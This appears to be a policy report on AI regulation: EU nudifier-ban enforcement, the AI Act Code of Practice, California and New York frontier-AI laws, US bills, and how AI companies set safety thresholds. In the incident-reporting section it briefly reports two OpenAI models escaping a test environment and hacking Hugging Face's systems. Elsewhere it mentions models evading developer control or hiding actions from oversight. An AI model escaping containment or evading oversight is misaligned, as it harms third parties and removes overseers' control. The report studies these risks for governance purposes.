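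The maximum fine is also much smaller for small companies. For a large company, it is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small or medium-sized company it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. A nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, and an authority would still have to find it and collect the money.

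### Did nudifiers leave the market?

Most of the largest nudifier sites did not close to EU visitors when the ban began, at least at first. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It may be the first product that Article 5 removed from the market, but it could also have closed for another reason.

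The sites mostly deal with consent by asking users to tick a box or click through a warning. This is hard to reconcile with the law, because the user may not be the person in the photograph.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic picture of an invented woman or man, to avoid violating anyone's privacy. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing the person in it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. These results suggest weak safeguards, but they do not prove that the sites broke the law, since undressing an invented adult is legal. A site could in theory recognise and refuse pictures of real people. Mantzarlis suggests that to check this, regulators would need to see how the sites process uploads, or let testers use photographs donated by real people.

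Even when a site is plainly illegal, its owner may be outside Europe and beyond the reach of a fine. The companies that these sites depend on are easier to reach. Some of the sites use services from Google and Cloudflare, which helps deliver and protect websites. At least two send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, which anyone can download. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and sellers of domain names to have a duty to check whom they serve. They also want search engines to drop all results for a site once authorities have seized it.

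### Product changes that came from other laws

The clearest change to a nudifying product came before the ban. The Brussels Times reported that X blocked Grok from undressing real people after the outcry in early 2026. Public anger and pressure from the DSA are more plausible causes than a law that had not yet passed. The ban may still help keep the block in place, because X would now risk an AI Act fine for removing it in the EU.

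Companies have held back other AI products in the EU for reasons unrelated to Article 5. In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold several new AI features there because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The same month, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Both decisions came before any of the bans applied, and Article 5 forbids neither product.

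A company may also have several reasons for one change. A shop that removes facial recognition cameras may be worried about data protection law, its customers or its costs. Attributing such a change to Article 5 would require at least a company statement that the ban was a reason for it, or evidence that the change coincided with the ban and happened only in the EU.

### What does an absence of cases mean?

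The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action in the first year of the bans, which could mean that companies are obeying them. A company that removes a banned feature, or never launches it in Europe, leaves little public evidence, and Article 5 does not require it to announce that it has stopped a banned practice. For example, the supplier of the call-centre software described earlier could switch from analysing voices to analysing transcripts, and outsiders would see an ordinary update.

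Weak enforcement would also produce no cases, and there is much better evidence for it. When most member states had no listed contact point, violations could have been common without leading to any cases. We can therefore infer almost nothing about compliance from the lack of cases before August 2026, and the four months since then are a short time for an investigation. The Commission had the same problem when it reviewed the list of bans, because it published its annual review before enforcement had begun. The review was out by early June 2026, according to the Portuguese government's notice *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026).

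Few companies may also have sold some of the banned products before the bans. A government score for every citizen, for example, was not a common product in Europe. Banning it might still be worthwhile if the ban stops someone from building it later, but the ban could fully succeed without changing what companies sell.

For nudifiers, the last explanation is clearly wrong, because the sites had millions of European visitors shortly before the ban. Full compliance is also hard to believe. The law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, which gave suppliers more than four months to add proper consent checks or leave the EU market. Yet nine of the ten largest sites were still available in the EU, with checks that looked inadequate. One day is too short to judge enforcement, though. A better test would repeat the count after regulators have had several months to act and include new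 sites as well as the original ten, since an owner can reopen a blocked site under another name.

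## How do laws limit the most capable models?

The EU and two American states have rules for the dangers that Article 5 of the AI Act leaves out, such as AI help with biological weapons. These rules mostly make each company write its own definition of unacceptable risk and hold the company to it.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act identifies these models mainly by training compute, but it sets no limit on how much systemic risk a model may pose.

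The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how companies can meet these duties. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls on each company to adopt a safety framework and use it to decide whether a model's risks are "acceptable", but does not define that word.

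### How a company applies the Code of Practice

The company starts by listing the systemic risks its model could pose. It has some discretion over the list but must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios showing how the harm could happen.

The company then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate", so the company can follow the Code without stating a risk threshold.

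Next, the company defines tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, which makes them capability thresholds. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must forecast when one of its models will reach that tier. It must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

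The company must add a safety margin before comparing a model with its tiers. Suppose it tests how often beginners complete a laboratory task related to growing a pathogen with the model's help. It has decided that a success rate of 30% would require extra safeguards, and the beginners succeed 24% of the time. But the tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities, and the model may improve later. If the company allows 8 percentage points for these possibilities, it has to treat the result as 32%, which is above its threshold. Samwald and colleagues do not set the size of the margin, but they require it to be "appropriate" and to account for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards.

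The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead. It may also have to restrict the model, delay its release or recall it.

Finally, the company sends the Commission's AI Office its full framework and a report on each model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the office does not have to rely entirely on the company's summary.

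The AI Office does not have to approve the model, but the company must submit its report by the time the model goes on sale. The office can accept the report up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has already sent its reasons for going ahead. The public may see much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

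Companies also have to report serious incidents. The first report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company's time to report starts when it learns that its model was involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the Code, a company would probably have to report an attack like that within five days.

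This procedure controls how a company reaches its decision much more tightly than it controls the result. A competitor of the imaginary company could set its tier at 50% instead of 30%, and with the same test result and margin, its model would pass without extra safeguards. The competitor would have to justify the higher figure, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure to compare it with.

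The research organisation METR (2025), which tests AI models, has published a safety framework template for companies to fill in, drawn mainly from the Code. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Who signed the Code?

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies to only a few of them, because most do not make sufficiently advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

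Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. When Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. It must assess and reduce systemic risk and find another way to show that it has done so. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in return for following the Code.

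### What can the Commission do to a company?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can demand documents, evaluate a model even before release, and restrict the model's access to the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters.

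A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay a fine of up to €300 million for breaking these rules, and up to €700 million for a prohibited practice. Losing access to the EU market might cost it more than either fine.

The Commission can also disagree with a company's definition of acceptable risk. It could find that a tier was too lenient even if the company applied it faithfully, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

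But the Commission needs enough staff to use that power well, and its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began. They have to examine frameworks and test results from companies that know their own models far better than they do, so the company's judgement will probably stand in most cases.

### What do California and New York require?

California's legislature first tried to set the limit on acceptable risk itself in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have prohibited companies from releasing or using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have required safeguards and outside audits before release, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

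A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of these results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

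SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion set the severity of the harms a company has to plan for, but the law does not state how likely such an incident must be before the company has to hold a model back. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Each company therefore decides how much of the risk it will accept.

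Companies also have to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law strengthens whistleblower protections (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025). The deadline for reports is normally 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

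New York's law changed in a similar way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury for at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

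The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

Both states considered a legal ban on unreasonable risk but instead required companies to publish and follow a safety framework. A company in either state can break the law by ignoring its own risk limit or lying about it, but setting the limit too high is much less likely to break the law.

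### Bills that would let the government decide

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most capable models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

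| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Stage | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised bill |
| Who would test models? | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
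| What would a release require? | Approval in advance | Meeting safety standards that the government sets | No binding federal safety standards |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Usually the company decides first. Under the EU Code, for example, it can release a model once it has judged the risk acceptable, and the AI Office may object later.

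The SAFE AI Act would also go further by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before they sell them. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests AI models for the government. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

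The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. It is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party, and its drafters were still asking for comments when they released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

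The FRONTIER Act would leave companies the most freedom. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the original version in July 2026, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original included a public register of frontier developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It would also have required Congress's audit office to check each year whether the organisations that audit AI companies were still independent of them. Auditors that depend on AI companies for work have a reason to be lenient with them.

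These bills would change who decides that a risk is unacceptable, but officials would still have to define "unacceptable". How strict a licence requirement is depends on the test for getting a licence. *Check Before Launch*, by the American think tank Third Way, describes CAISI as a possible filter that would catch models with "unacceptably high risks" and let safer ones through. To do this, CAISI would need the same tiers, tests and margins that companies now write for themselves.

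### Government approval without a law

The US government began to influence model releases before Congress acted. In summer 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. In July, the Trump administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, this formalised government approval of frontier releases.

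No statute made OpenAI wait, and the process the White House had set up in Executive Order 14409 for reviewing models before release was voluntary. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A company that publishes a framework at least tells outsiders roughly where its limit is. If officials decide case by case under unpublished standards, neither the company nor the public can know the limit in advance.

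On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The White House later set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

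The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until then, auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the accord gives them no common standard for judging whether those rules are good enough. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would break its commitment but not the law.

### Should companies write their own definitions?

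The best argument for leaving the definition to companies is that they know the most. A developer sees a model's training and early test results before anyone else, and often has a stronger, unreleased model to compare it with. Researchers are also still learning how to test for dangerous abilities, which Samwald and colleagues call "an evolving challenge". They want regulators to recognise companies that find better methods. If legislators wrote a particular test into law, it could soon become useless to regulators because every new model would pass it.

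A company can also rewrite its framework in weeks, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. But a company can weaken its limits just as quickly, and SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The EU Code is stricter because it requires a framework to remain at least "state of the art" after each update, though the AI Office would have to argue about what that means.

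Government evaluations may add little if the evaluator doesn't have enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. The MONITOR Act would avoid that loophole by requiring approval, but a shortage of evaluators could then delay safe models too.

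Critics reply that companies have too much to gain from a lenient definition. A stricter limit can delay a product while competitors sell theirs. Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards. They pointed out that neither lawmakers nor the public can properly see whether companies keep their safety commitments.

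These are mostly political statements and do not show that a particular company set its limit too high in order to make money. The point about visibility is stronger because it applies even to companies with good intentions. SB 53 and the EU Code help by making companies disclose more, but the companies still produce most of the evidence.

Companies can also try to shape the laws that would replace their own rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. Hashim infers that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Whether or not that is right, a company that lobbies for a particular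 limit has much the same conflict of interest as one that writes the limit itself.

The Code tries to reduce the conflict of interest inside companies. One way to comply is to have a senior executive monitor systemic risk without also running research or products. This gives the executive a reason to object to a risky launch, although they still work for a company that wants to launch.

Penalties for breaking a safety framework may also encourage companies to write vaguer ones, unless the regulator can reject a framework for being vague. A promise to stop at a precise, strict threshold is easy to enforce, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" action at some "significant" level of risk. The EU has more scope than California to reject vague frameworks.

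Two companies with tiers of 30% and 50% could also treat equally capable models differently, and the more cautious one would bear the extra cost. A single government threshold would fix this inconsistency, but if the government set it badly, every company would make the same mistake. Governments can also fail to settle on a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

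Governments could instead set the limit on risk themselves, as nuclear regulators do, and leave companies to show that they meet it. California has already defined the size of incident that such a limit could cover, at 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, but it has not set a maximum probability. If the law required the yearly chance of such an incident to stay below, say, 1 in 10,000, companies would at least be aiming at the same limit, though they would still disagree about whether a given model met it.

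## How do AI companies decide that a model is too dangerous?

AI companies compare a model's abilities with thresholds they wrote themselves, then judge whether their safeguards are strong enough. They explain this method in published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. These three frameworks have much the same structure, and none gives a number for how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI use separate documents to comply with laws such as California's SB 53.

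### The common form of a safety framework

METR first proposed such documents, under the name "responsible scaling policies", according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Companies now follow roughly these steps, with biological weapons as the example:

1. The company names a danger, such as a terrorist attack with a deadly pathogen.
2. It describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that attack much more likely. This is the capability threshold.
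3. It tests whether a model can do this or comes close.
4. If so, it adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions.
5. Someone senior decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google sets a threshold by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and looking for the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar method, but they would have the company first state how much risk is too much, a step Google skips.

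### Which dangers count?

OpenAI tracks three dangers most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It adds a danger to this list only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for advanced AI to cause the harm;
- OpenAI can measure the relevant ability;
- the harm is severe;
- the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it on that scale or at that cost with older tools, such as those of 2021;
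- the damage is immediate or impossible to repair.

Even a very serious danger can fail these criteria because it is hard to study. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a topic for further research, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

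The other companies set different thresholds. Google has one for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, and it groups nuclear and radiological weapons with biological and chemical ones. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

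The companies also disagree about how bad a harm must be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic refers to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but puts no figure on either.

OpenAI defines severe harm differently in two of its own documents. The Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths, while the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Both documents describe the dangerous biological abilities in almost the same words, which suggests that the figure for harm probably did little to determine the threshold. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework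 the foundation of its approach, so its stricter definition of severity still matters for the company's own decisions.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Each company has a threshold for models that could help people with limited skills or resources carry out a biological attack. The table compares these thresholds. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
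|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| What the model can do | Significantly help people make or obtain such weapons, and use them, with potentially catastrophic damage | Give meaningful help that enables people to create known threats | Help people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Assumed user | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
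| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Test | Not fixed in advance | Automated tests, with deeper studies if needed | "Early warning" tests, plus expert analysis |
| Main safeguards | Filters, access controls, attempts to break the filters, security | Protection against misuse and theft | Protection against misuse and theft, with a written safety case |
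| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" |

Small differences in wording could lead to different decisions. For example, a model might help a biology graduate grow a known pathogen but not spread it. This model seems to cross OpenAI's threshold, because helping to create the threat is enough. Anthropic's threshold refers to both creating and using the weapon, so the same model might stay below it. Google would have to estimate how much the help adds to expected harm, which depends on how many people would try this and whether they could spread the pathogen unaided.

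Google's threshold is the closest of these to a risk threshold because it uses expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity. But Google does not give a figure for "severe", so outsiders cannot tell where the threshold is.

Google and OpenAI also have different users in mind. A trained virologist with little money could count as a low-resourced actor for Google, but is not the novice that OpenAI describes.

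Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second, higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The weapon must also be one that the team would need one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to produce if it had no AI better than the best models of 2023.

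A model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Google has no higher threshold for these weapons.

### How do they test for the danger?

No company can ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so the tests measure how well a model handles parts of the task. OpenAI divides the process into five stages: having the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. Experts write questions about each stage, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what someone could get from the model after defeating its safety training.

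OpenAI runs automated tests on every new model that its framework covers, having decided beforehand which scores count as warning signs. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or tests by outside organisations. It then bases its judgement on all the evidence, not on a high score alone.

OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. According to its Frontier Governance Framework, the company has sometimes assumed that a model had reached a threshold when it could not rule that out.

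Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below the dangerous level. When a model reaches one, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The margin matters because Google runs the full assessment only before a model's first external release and after sufficiently important changes, not on every version. If the closer examination shows that the model is still far from the dangerous level, Google may move the alert threshold.

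Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold because, it says, AI is developing too fast. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. This lets Anthropic drop a test that has stopped being informative, but it makes it harder for outsiders to say beforehand what result should worry the company.

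### How good do the safeguards have to be?

OpenAI lists three ways to argue that its safeguards against malicious users are sufficient. It can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring catches misuse before it does much harm, or that only people it trusts have access. For each safeguard, the company chooses how to measure its effectiveness and the level it must reach.

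But OpenAI does not publish those levels in the framework, which only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version is more sensibly organised than the old one, but that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and so "the PF isn't much of a commitment". This criticism seems right for anyone who wants to check OpenAI's decision from outside. A filter that stops 99% of attempts and one that stops 99.99% could both "sufficiently minimize" a risk, depending on how many people try and what happens if one succeeds.

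Google asks its staff for a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic's risk reports explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Both companies therefore weigh benefits when deciding whether a risk is what Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would call tolerable. An EU ban allows much less scope for that judgement.

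The companies must also stop thieves from copying a model's files, since a thief could remove the filters. Google recommends security roughly equal to the second of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons probably couldn't steal it.

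### Who makes the decision?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, but the chief executive or their appointee decides. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's safety policy, decide whether a model is too dangerous. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. The policy requires a full outside review only when the report covers an especially capable model and leaves out important information, although the trust can request a review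 at other times.

Google does not name the person or committee that decides. It refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to "the appropriate governance function".

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release also run the business that would profit from releasing it. Boards and advisers may restrain them, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the decision.

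### When are safeguards due?

OpenAI defines two levels of ability for each danger it tracks. An ability is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts create new threats, or makes a biological threat without human help |
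| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

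Before OpenAI releases a model with High biological abilities to customers, it must have safeguards against misuse. It must have security against theft earlier, while the model is still in development. For a model with High cyber abilities, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself behaving harmfully before using it widely inside the company. A model with High self-improvement abilities requires only security against theft.

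If a model has a Critical ability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to sell the model. OpenAI had not specified these safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it was to "halt further development" until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model developed a Critical ability.

OpenAI's first Critical model arrived while the 2025 version of its safety framework was still in use. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks earlier, it had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. At the end of September, it was still working on rules for the safety documents that staff should write before a major training run continues, according to its *Towards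 safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Google also has two kinds of threshold. A "critical capability level" marks a risk of severe harm, and a "tracked capability level", which Google introduced in April 2026, marks a risk of significant but less severe harm. For example, a model reaches the tracked level for weapons if it gives people with limited resources enough help to create a real risk of a smaller attack. Google must assess the remaining risk at both levels but requires a safety case only at the critical one.

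For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. Inside the company, it relies on ordinary controls such as background checks and access limits. It is stricter about AI research, where the danger could arise even if no customer uses the model. If a model can substantially speed up AI development, or can hide its actions well enough to get around basic oversight, Google must also find the risk acceptable before high-risk internal uses, such as automating its own research.

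These timings make sense if the main danger is a malicious customer. They give less protection against theft during development or against a model that causes harm during internal testing, so the companies also add security measures and, for some abilities, internal safeguards.

### What does Anthropic promise to do alone?

Anthropic divides its safeguards into those it plans to provide regardless of what its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

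When a model could help with known biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for developers. It plans to keep its existing filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now, and expects this to meet its recommendation. Its plans and recommendations differ more for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to defeat its safeguards or steal the model, which would probably require RAND's fourth security level. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on how to detect them.

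Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to make its models safer while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI develops, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did.

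The change makes the document a more candid account of what Anthropic will do under pressure, but it weakens the link companies accepted at the Seoul summit between crossing a threshold and refusing to proceed. Under its current policy, Anthropic could still sell a model that crossed a threshold and fell short of the safeguards the company recommends for everyone, if its leaders judged the benefits worth the risk. They would have to publish their reasoning but could leave out sensitive details.

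### Marginal risk and how it adds up

Anthropic's argument depends partly on marginal risk, and the size of that risk depends heavily on what a company counts as existing already.

Meta made this comparison central to its first framework, published in February 2025. A model reached the framework's highest risk level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed. A model did not meet this test if people could already do the same thing with other tools. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its own five criteria, including the requirement that a harm be "net new".

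Comparing each new model with the last one on the market can hide a large increase in total risk. If companies release five models in turn, and each raises the risk of a catastrophe by 10% over the level just before it, the total increase is about 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61).

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 21% |
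| Third | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% |

If every company refuses to add more than 15% to the current level, all five models pass, and so would the next five. If they measure the same 15% limit from the starting level, the second model fails. In the first case, no company has to be dishonest or careless, because each can correctly say that its own model made little difference.

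OpenAI and Google measure dangerous abilities against fixed baselines, so their thresholds do not rise each time a competitor releases a model. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. But both companies consider competitors when they judge whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and Google considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. A model can therefore cross a fixed threshold and still get weaker safeguards because similar models are available.

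The case for considering competitors is that withholding a model achieves little when an equivalent already exists. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company that withholds its own does not hinder terrorists, but it does deprive honest customers, including researchers who might use the model to develop vaccines. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work, since filters that block terrorists block some biologists too.

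This argument is good when the tools are equivalent, but equivalence is difficult to establish. Two models with the same test scores may differ in how reliably they help a novice through a long project, or in how easily users can get around their filters. A second equivalent model also makes the danger harder to remove, because withdrawing one after an attack does little good while a competitor still sells the other, and the competitor can use the same argument to keep selling it.

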